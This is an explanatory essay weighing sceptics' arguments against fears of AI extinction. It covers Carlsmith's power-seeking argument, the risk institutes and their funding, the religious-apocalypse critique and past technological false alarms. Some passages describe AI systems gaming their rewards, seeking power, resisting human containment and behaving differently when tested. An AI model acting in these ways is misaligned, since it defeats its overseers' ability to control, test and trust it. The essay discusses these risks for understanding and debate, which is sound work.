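# Is the fear of AI catastrophe overstated? The sceptics' arguments and the criticism of existential-risk funding

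## The concern about human extinction and the people who study it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or some other permanent loss on that scale. A handful of philosophers and programmers began writing about it around 2000. Since then, the heads of leading AI companies have publicly endorsed the concern, and several nonprofits and university centres now focus mainly on it. Some critics say the danger is imaginary or wildly overstated. Others object to the organisations that study it, which rely heavily on a few rich funders.

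The two complaints call for different evidence. Whether AI could end humanity depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them. The institutes' funding and working habits determine whether they are good judges of that risk, though they could be right about it even if they are poorly placed to judge.

### What "existential" means

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

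A disaster is existential if humanity can never recover from it, whatever the death toll. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable risks, though he called both extremely horrible. Dangers of that size are usually called catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large loss of life or social collapse, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential disaster does not have to kill everyone. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists three forms besides extinction: humanity stagnates permanently, reaches the height of its technology in an irreparably bad condition, or reaches it in good condition and then ruins its prospects.

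Bostrom also counts as a risk anything that people cannot rule out at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the test still comes first on Bostrom's list of man-made existential risks because the people who ran it had some reason to doubt that it was safe.

Few writers keep to these definitions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides blur the distinction between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential", including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears the danger, and Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on it. They propose using "existential" only for extinction. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) likewise recommended "extinction risk" in some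 contexts, because everyone understands it. The wider sense is still useful for AI, because in the best-developed argument humans permanently lose power, but some might survive.

### The argument in four steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its six premises, which concern the years up to 2070, can be reduced to four steps.

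1. AI comes to exceed humans. Carlsmith needs only systems that beat the best people at work that confers power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power would do for their plans. Other writers have superintelligence in mind, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good described in 1965: once AI does the work of improving AI, each version speeds up the next and growth feeds on itself. Carlsmith's argument works without one.

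2. Its goals differ from ours. An AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend is misaligned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells some small cases. Engineers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top; it learned to stand the red brick on end. Another system, which had trained at opening chests with keys, took to collecting keys and ignoring the chests. AI safety research, the work meant to keep AI systems under control and acting as intended, is in large part an attempt to break the argument at this step.

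3. It seeks power. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. No malice comes into it: in an early example of Bostrom's, a superintelligence that has orders to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

4. People cannot stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith observes, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable planner with contrary aims would work against the people trying to contain it, and if enough such systems escaped control, humanity could lose its power for good.

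The steps depend on one another, and critics have attacked every one of them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that a general tendency to seek power leads to catastrophe only if developers cannot reliably remove it before they release a system and the system is capable enough to do enormous harm. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 41 per cent for the whole; at 30 per cent a step, the result is below 1 per cent. Carlsmith first arrived at roughly 5 per cent by 2070 and a year later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, gives a shorter list of much the same premises and calls them "plausible but not certain".

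People could also cause disaster by using AI to make weapons, especially engineered pathogens, even if no AI is misaligned. But most of the argument over extinction, and most of the sceptics' replies, concern loss of control.

### The institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest of the institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a machine to share human values would be a serious problem, and the group began working on that instead. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now describes extinction as "the default outcome" and wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the problem.

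Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted nineteen. By the institute's own account of its dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The dispute has no bearing on whether the institute's research was sound.

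Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012. CSER's *About us* names its founders as the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its staff study biological and environmental dangers alongside AI. In 2014 Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded the Future of Life Institute, which is more of a campaigning body. It holds conferences, makes grants and organises open letters. The institute's *Our history* describes its 2015 grant programme as the world's first peer-reviewed one for AI safety.

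The last two organisations on the list are newer. The Center for AI Safety, which opened in San Francisco in 2022, combines research with advocacy. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, started inside another nonprofit and became independent in December 2023. Its staff test the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, to see whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR says its purpose is to collect evidence on that question, while MIRI is already sure of the answer.

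### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the money for this work comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. MIRI has received grants from Effective Altruism Funds and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with roots in the movement, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Carlsmith wrote the 2021 report as an employee of Open Philanthropy.

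Effective altruism began with questions such as which health charity saves the most lives per pound. It came to care about superintelligence largely through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Bostrom's 2013 paper borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but Parfit thought the difference between the wars was much bigger because only the second would prevent all later human history.

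Bostrom then quantified the argument. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, some 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The calculation rests on contestable assumptions: that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, that creating an extra happy life is as good as adding one of equal value by any other means, and that anyone can tell whether a given project has changed the probability by so little.

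The fear of AI catastrophe does not depend on longtermism. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a cut-off partly because many readers, or their children, should live to see it. For anyone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster by then, the danger to people already alive is reason enough to worry. Longtermism matters mainly when the probability is tiny and only the size of the future keeps the expected loss large.

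### Two public statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. In *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, Hendrix (2023) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who was funding and advising the institute. The total later passed 31,000, but the labs did not pause.

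A signature on that letter is weak evidence of belief in extinction risk. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". Gary Marcus, who doubts that today's language models lead to general intelligence, signed it. The first work cited in the letter's notes is a paper on the dangers of language models co-written by Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of extinction talk.

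On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it was kept short because people found the worst risks hard to raise in public, and the organisers wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Signers did not have to give a probability or say how extinction would happen. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the statement itself.

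Governments then took up the subject. International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but officials turned to other matters at the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomed the change. The Future of Life Institute responded to the changing mood with a 2025 statement, which has some 134,000 signatures and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

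### What the critics claim

The critics make eight separate claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the rest.

Three of the sceptics' arguments concern the danger itself. The first is that some step in the case for catastrophe is false or has too little support. Thorstad, for example, holds that the leading defences of step three do not show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The second is that past alarms were false, so this one probably is too. The strength of this argument depends on the reference class, the set of similar past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, and it is far from obvious which cases resemble superintelligence. The third is that the probability is unknowable. Carlsmith called the 5 per cent figure "highly-unstable", and even superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate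 short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments, have no such record on questions like this. But if the probability is unknowable, that also undercuts sceptics who put it near zero.

Two more criticisms are about priorities and could be true even if the danger is real. Some critics say the money would do more good elsewhere. Others say talk of extinction does harm, chiefly by drawing attention away from misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy. The Brookings article makes a modest version of this kind of criticism, ranking extinction below more urgent problems while still supporting continued research on misalignment.

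The remaining three objections are about the believers. Critics say that the belief is religious in character, an old story of doom and salvation in technical language. They say that the alarm is self-serving, since it makes a company's product sound powerful and may lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. They also say that the researchers depend on their funders and will not readily reach conclusions that would lose them their grants. If true, these are good reasons to give less weight to an expert's word, which matters a great deal to anyone whose belief rests on a list of famous signatures, but they don't refute any of the four steps. Sceptics have ties of their own, too. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor. On the other side, one of Swoboda's co-authors on the paper assessing the popular objections works for the Future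 of Life Institute.

People can accept the charge of dependence and still fear the outcome. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, did both in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, asking for donations to expand METR's monitoring of the AI industry for catastrophic risk while conceding that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". For example, it was willing to take gifts, within limits, from people who worked at the AI labs. METR has since stopped accepting donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it still relies on those companies for free use of the models it tests.

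## Whether the fear is religious apocalypse in technical form

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, did the most to develop the comparison between AI and religious prophecy, drawing on books by people who looked forward to superintelligence. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypse: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular science, especially in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

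### Geraci's evidence

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, draws detailed parallels between religious apocalypses and the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, good people suffer under the forces of evil, and sin taints everyone. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the problem is the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst part of dying. Geraci sees this as dividing the world in two, with minds on the valuable side and bodies on the other.

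Ancient apocalyptic writers expected God to defeat evil soon, according to a fixed plan. Kurzweil expects the Singularity, when machine intelligence rapidly overtakes ours, and derives it from a "Law of Accelerating Returns" under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, suggested that the rise of such machines may be inherent in the laws of physics.

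The faithful were then to be saved and live for ever in God's kingdom in glorified, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly expect people to copy their minds into machines, live on as software, and simulate the dead so exactly that the copies are as good as the originals. Geraci and Robinson (2019) write in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the order of events also matches. They compare Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth, which comes before the planet's final destruction, with a technological paradise that comes before machines replace biological life.

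Geraci also draws a contrast with Japan, where the indigenous religion, Shinto, finds sacred power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots, and Japanese writers on robots did not need a story of apocalypse. Geraci concludes that religious background affects what people expect of machines, though he admits that the subject needs far more data.

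The parallels with Moravec and Kurzweil are close. But in 2010 Geraci was studying the promises' influence, and said they mattered "whether or not they are plausible". He went further in his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, writing that the connections "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies", since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He conceded that a chart of measured progress is better evidence than a vision in the night. His main example of the gap between actual products and the prophecies was software that suggests replies to emails, and AI has since advanced so far that the example has lost most of its force.

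A larger difficulty is that nearly all of this evidence concerns hope rather than fear. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe, set out in the previous section, does not depend on a soul separate from the body, uploaded minds or a fixed plan. People who sign letters calling for a pause think humans can prevent the disaster. Like religious apocalypse, the fear does involve a coming break in history and a being that overpowers us. In the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot stresses this overpowering being, and calls the superintelligence of the doom scenario "quasi-magical".

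### One creed or several

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once worked among longtermists, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the hope and the fear belong together. Their 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises, groups seven ideologies under one acronym:

- transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings by technology
- extropianism, its first organised form
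- singularitarianism, which centres on the intelligence explosion
- cosmism, which adds the settling and re-engineering of space
- rationalism, a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres say the seven ideologies all descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and all promise both utopia and apocalypse. They also say that followers show discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, and that the ideologies have great influence, thanks partly to billionaire backers.

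In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres argued that "accelerationists" and "doomers" imagine the same future, in which people become digital and immortal and colonise space. In this account, they differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to kill everyone first. Yudkowsky, who went from hastening the Singularity to fearing it, is the best example for reading the fear as a religious apocalypse in technical form.

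The history is useful, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Gebru and Torres also think that building artificial general intelligence, a system meant to do any task, is inherently unsafe, because engineers cannot design proper tests for something with no defined use. They disagree with Yudkowsky about what the danger is and who should define it.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will determine much of the future. Brennan compares this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats. Torres's mistake, in Brennan's view, is to treat the assumptions behind a conversation as a creed that everyone in it holds, when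 an effective altruist can fear advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also denies that Torres's disagreement with longtermists is really about values. Whatever their philosophy, Brennan argues, people who think AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, while those who don't will worry more about the climate.

There is some evidence for that last claim. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which they sorted into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, one from an optimist and one from a pessimist, and found that 82 per cent of the pairs were contradictory. The contradictions came mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman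 Yampolskiy both find extinction unacceptable and agree on what today's systems can do, but disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. However, the study covers only the reasons people gave in public, and critics who suspect a religious motive doubt that these are the real reasons.

### The cult and the life cycle

Andreessen (2023) made the accusation most bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that concern about AI risk has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". As evidence, he quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism with AI terms inserted in brackets. The definition describes a devout group that brings about or survives a great upheaval and is rewarded in a purified world, which Andreessen equates with "AI bans". The comparison is strained because a ban would leave the world much as it is, and the believers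 would die with everyone else if the disaster came.

Andreessen's questions about evidence are better. He asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's text, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but complains that calling people cultists doesn't answer whether it will. Andreessen also has some ties to the other camp. According to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, his Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList".

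*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, makes a more careful case that relies little on religion. Landau-Taylor sets aside the Christian millenarians because they expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas modern prophets of doom expect technology to bring destruction. He dates the popular fear of technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War. The Industrial Revolution produced no such panic, and the worry that Britain's coal would run out never spread much beyond intellectuals.

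Landau-Taylor describes how predictions of apocalypse commonly develop. Thinkers identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and within their assumptions they are usually right. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of it happening in a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully label as such. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the picture without the labels. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. With AI, Landau-Taylor objects to the jump from "possible in principle" to "soon". He offers the pattern as a reason for suspicion, not a refutation, and still wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

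### When an origin counts against a belief

Most people who mention the resemblance don't say what follows from it. A student essay, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, argues that the parallel with religious narratives should make AI predictions at least somewhat less credible. Its author is 95 per cent sure of this, but unsure how much less credible the predictions become. The author also admits to distrusting anything that looks like a religious narrative, a distrust that readers with other views may not share.

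Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Andreessen traces the fear of our own inventions to the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire, but he also grants that fire can burn down entire cities, so his own example shows that a fear found in myth can be justified. A belief's origin does count against it when the people who hold it would do so whether or not it were true, because then their believing it isn't evidence for it.

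Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that experts are three times as likely to sound the alarm if it is real as if it isn't. On hearing the alarm, the reader should raise that estimate to about 14 per cent. If a taste for doom would lead the experts to sound the alarm either way, the reader should stay at 5 per cent. A successful debunking therefore cancels the experts' testimony, but it gives no reason to go below the original estimate.

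It also leaves the arguments alone. A reader can check Carlsmith's premises without knowing what moved Carlsmith to write them down.

### Would they believe it anyway?

Some conduct suggests that people would hold a belief whatever the evidence. They tend not to say what would change their minds, and they keep the belief when its predictions fail. In an extreme case described by Geraci and Robinson, the English prophet Joanna Southcott died in 1814 saying that she was pregnant with a messiah, and an autopsy found no pregnancy. A century later a group in Bedford, the Panacea Society, decided that its leader, Mabel Barltrop, was the missing child. The society's last member died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Christ to return.

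Some of the arguments for AI catastrophe can be tested. Nobody could observe human extinction and report it, but people could observe several of the steps leading to it. Carlsmith's argument fails if AI of the required ability doesn't arrive by 2070, and becomes much weaker if developers learn to remove power-seeking reliably. METR's tests can produce evidence for or against the fear. MIRI's view that extinction is the default result of building superintelligence too early is harder to test, because the decisive experiment is to build it. Andreessen's complaint would fully apply to anyone who treats an AI's bad behaviour as a warning and its good behaviour as probable deceit, because no behaviour could then reassure them.

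Some people who fear AI catastrophe have changed their views substantially. Yudkowsky reversed his position on speeding up AI, and Carlsmith's estimate of the risk roughly doubled in a year. This willingness to revise sets them apart from the Panacea Society. But both men became more fearful, so neither case shows that good news would make them less afraid. Torres left longtermism because they thought it was doing harm, not because they had found AI to be safer than they had supposed.

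Palladium cites the zoologist Paul Ehrlich as someone who failed to revise his expectation of doom. His book *The Population Bomb* popularised the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. The collapse didn't come, and Ehrlich later became a chief organiser of the campaign to spread the theory of nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor sees a wider habit of keeping the expectation of doom and replacing the mechanism. A test for those who fear AI is whether they would still expect catastrophe, for a new reason, if power-seeking, for example, turned out to be easy to remove.

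Believers in AI catastrophe differ on whether to set dates, and critics can treat a date as prophecy or the lack of one as evasion. Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report on when "transformative AI" might arrive acknowledged that it assumed a relatively unrealistic path of development because that path was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, added a note saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year, with median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky refuses to give dates. Landau-Taylor thinks such caution conveniently ensures that nobody is ever publicly proved wrong.

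That criticism is fair to Yudkowsky's refusal to give a date, but unfair to forecasters who give a median. A forecaster with a median of 2030 gives the event an even chance of happening by then, and ought to lose credibility as later years pass without it. Southcott's followers never gave a number that anyone could hold against them. Yudkowsky may also have missed an earlier date. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru asked whether he hadn't once expected the Singularity in 2023, and Torres replied only that this was a long time ago.

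People outside the movement also fear AI catastrophe, and the basic idea is far older than the movement. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots rise against people. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote of a technological Singularity in 1958, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share the fear, made their names by building the technology. Even Andreessen accepts that some of the "true believers" are real innovators.

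It is harder to show that people reached this fear independently than to show who voiced it first. Good advised his readers to take science fiction seriously, so he was drawing on the same stock of stories as everyone else. And if Palladium is right that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found AI labs, their agreement with him can't count as independent confirmation.

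Outsiders also used to think human-level AI was possible but not urgent. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the Singularity. According to Geraci, most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all thought this was centuries away at the earliest. That estimate now looks much too long. Gebru remembers people in the field laughing at Musk's warnings about AI, some years before such talk became respectable. One explanation for the change is that the machines got better. Gebru's is that money arrived, and researchers had to accept the new outlook or work around it. Both could be true, and the argument from resemblance gives no way to decide between them.

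On this evidence, the comparison with a cult fails for people who publish their premises and probabilities, but it has more force against those who are certain and name no result that would change their minds.

### The promise of salvation and the precedent of the bomb

If resemblance to religion discredits a belief about AI, it counts more against the optimists, from whom Geraci took his examples. Wendland (2022), in *Are machines allowed to (be able to) think?*, describes the Way of the Future, a short-lived church that the multimillionaire Levandowski founded in California with an artificial intelligence as its intended god. Andreessen announces "good news" in his essay and promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". An article on the Genetic Literacy Project site calls his later manifesto for techno-optimism a religious catechism because so many of its sentences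 begin "We believe".

Andreessen therefore cannot use the argument without undermining his own case, whereas Gebru and Torres can use it because they reject the promise of AI as well as the threat. Their version counts against the assumption, shared by those who welcome AI and those who fear it, that it will soon far exceed us. Here, too, the argument can only remove a reason for trusting the people who make that prediction, and it doesn't affect any direct evidence of what the systems can do.

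Secular fears have been expressed in religious language before, and some of the danger was real. In his 1932 book on people and metals, T. A. Rickard warned that civilisation would perish by its own weapons, and invoked Daniel, Nineveh and the Gadarene swine. In a parliamentary debate on disarmament the same year, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attack from the air. In the war that followed, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, and by Palladium's estimate about 7 per cent of Europe's people died, though few of them from the new weapons. Civilisation survived, but a listener who dismissed Rickard for sounding like a preacher would have badly underestimated the danger of the next fifteen years.

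Fear of nuclear weapons followed the same pattern. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Albert Einstein and scientists from the bomb project, set its Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. Landau-Taylor regards the clock as a way of dressing up a feeling. He doubts that nuclear war would end civilisation but accepts that it could kill a hundred million people, which in this report's terms makes the risk catastrophic but not existential. The image of midnight would suit either kind of risk. The precedent gives limited support to those who fear AI, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities when the clock first appeared, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

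The resemblance to religious apocalypse does help explain which dangers the public notices. Landau-Taylor points out that engineered pandemics never became a popular apocalypse on the scale of nuclear war or global warming, partly because they fit less neatly into the story of an industrial civilisation destroyed by its own pride. AI fits that story very well, so it would probably have drawn a large and frightened audience even if the case for the danger were weak. The size of that audience is therefore poor evidence that the case is strong.

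## What past predictions of technological disaster show

Sceptics who argue from history list past warnings of technological disaster, count how many came true, and use the proportion as a starting probability for AI catastrophe. If very few came true, anyone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity needs unusually good evidence to justify an estimate so far above the starting probability. The result depends on which warnings are included and what counts as coming true, and the cases that sceptics usually cite are less alike than a simple count suggests.

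### Alarms that were wrong

In the 1860s, members of the House of Commons worried that Britain would exhaust the coal on which its industrial lead depended. An 1861 survey had estimated how much coal there was, but nobody had studied closely how fast a growing economy would use it. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), the economist William Stanley Jevons hoped the subject would make his name and wrote a book on it in one summer.

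In *The Coal Question*, Jevons predicted that coal would become expensive and that Britain would lose its lead as a result. He took coal consumption to be growing at about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles every twenty years and is 31 times as large after a century. People often cite the book as a failed prophecy that the coal would run out, but Jevons called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and made fun of readers who imagined Britain's furnaces suddenly going cold.

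Jevons did not foresee that oil and gas would replace coal for many uses. British coal output peaked in 1913 and then declined, without ruining the country. His guess at the growth rate was better. According to the blog post *the coal question* (2012), the world's use of fossil fuels grew at roughly 3.5 per cent a year until the 1970s.

Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s failed more completely, as high-yielding wheat and rice spread across Asia. He can't claim that his warning saved anyone, because he wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve despite any emergency programmes.

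The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources cheap, and challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. In 1980 Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men put $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), all five became cheaper and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.

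The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data article, reran it for every decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. She still thinks Simon was nearer the truth, because the five metals cost about the same as in 1900 although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price in the 1980s to a new extraction method, which is the kind of innovation Simon had in mind.

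Jevons and Ehrlich both extended a trend and underrated how people respond to scarcity by paying more, searching harder and switching to substitutes. That correction takes years or decades, and it works partly because coal can't act to stop people replacing it. Carlsmith's argument concerns a capable planner that resists being replaced, and a failure that may leave nobody able to try again. The two cases are good evidence against forecasts of shortage but not much evidence about AI.

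Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, produced a warning closer to the one about AI because it concerned machines that copy themselves. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers" that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, and warned that artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought it to a wide public. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He thought no shield against such machines was workable, so he proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research.

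No one built an assembler in those twenty years. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid had pointed out that nobody had set out a route from computer simulations of such devices to working ones. They accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They also thought Joy had ignored society's ability to hold back a technology. Protests and consumer boycotts had just stalled genetically modified crops, which had looked unstoppable a year earlier.

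Brown and Duguid were right about nanotechnology, but they were just as sure about robots. They wrote that machine intelligence was "profoundly hampered" by an inability to learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's common sense or command of language. Machines that learn now hold conversations and write software, so a fair count of failed predictions has to include reassuring ones like theirs.

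Grey goo also doesn't belong on a list of dangers that turned out to be harmless. Assemblers didn't arrive when Joy predicted, and because nobody has built one, nobody has found out what a bad one would do. The same is true of superintelligence. Its absence so far is evidence against predictions that it would be here by now, but very little evidence about what would happen if it came.

### Alarms that scientists checked and dismissed

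In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller first raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat made enough of them fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the bomb, calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

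Teller and two colleagues gave a fuller analysis in a 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces its summary. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they found that hot air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts that they did not rule out the reaction spreading in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

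The story usually includes a figure for the odds of disaster, and that figure is doubtful. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had let the test go ahead because the odds were slightly below a threshold. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives it as three in a million, nine times higher, and doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of disaster.

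In an article for the public soon after the war, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination. By the time of the interview he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Alarms tend to look foolish once somebody has competently answered them, which makes them easy to add to a list of false alarms. But this one was safe to dismiss because of a calculation from well-understood physics, and AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a system more capable than they are.

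Biologists used experiments to test their fears about genetic engineering. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. The safeguards included using bacteria bred so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

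American government scientists later put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, and regulators relaxed most of the rules through the late 1970s and the 1980s. No epidemic followed. The danger was apparently small from the start, but the people at Asilomar had no way of knowing that, and the precautions let them find out without giving up much. Researchers could learn about spliced bacteria in general from a small sample, and the bacteria could not behave differently in response to being tested. AI researchers cannot assume that a small sample of systems will represent the rest, or that a system will behave the same way when it is tested.

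### An alarm that work may have averted

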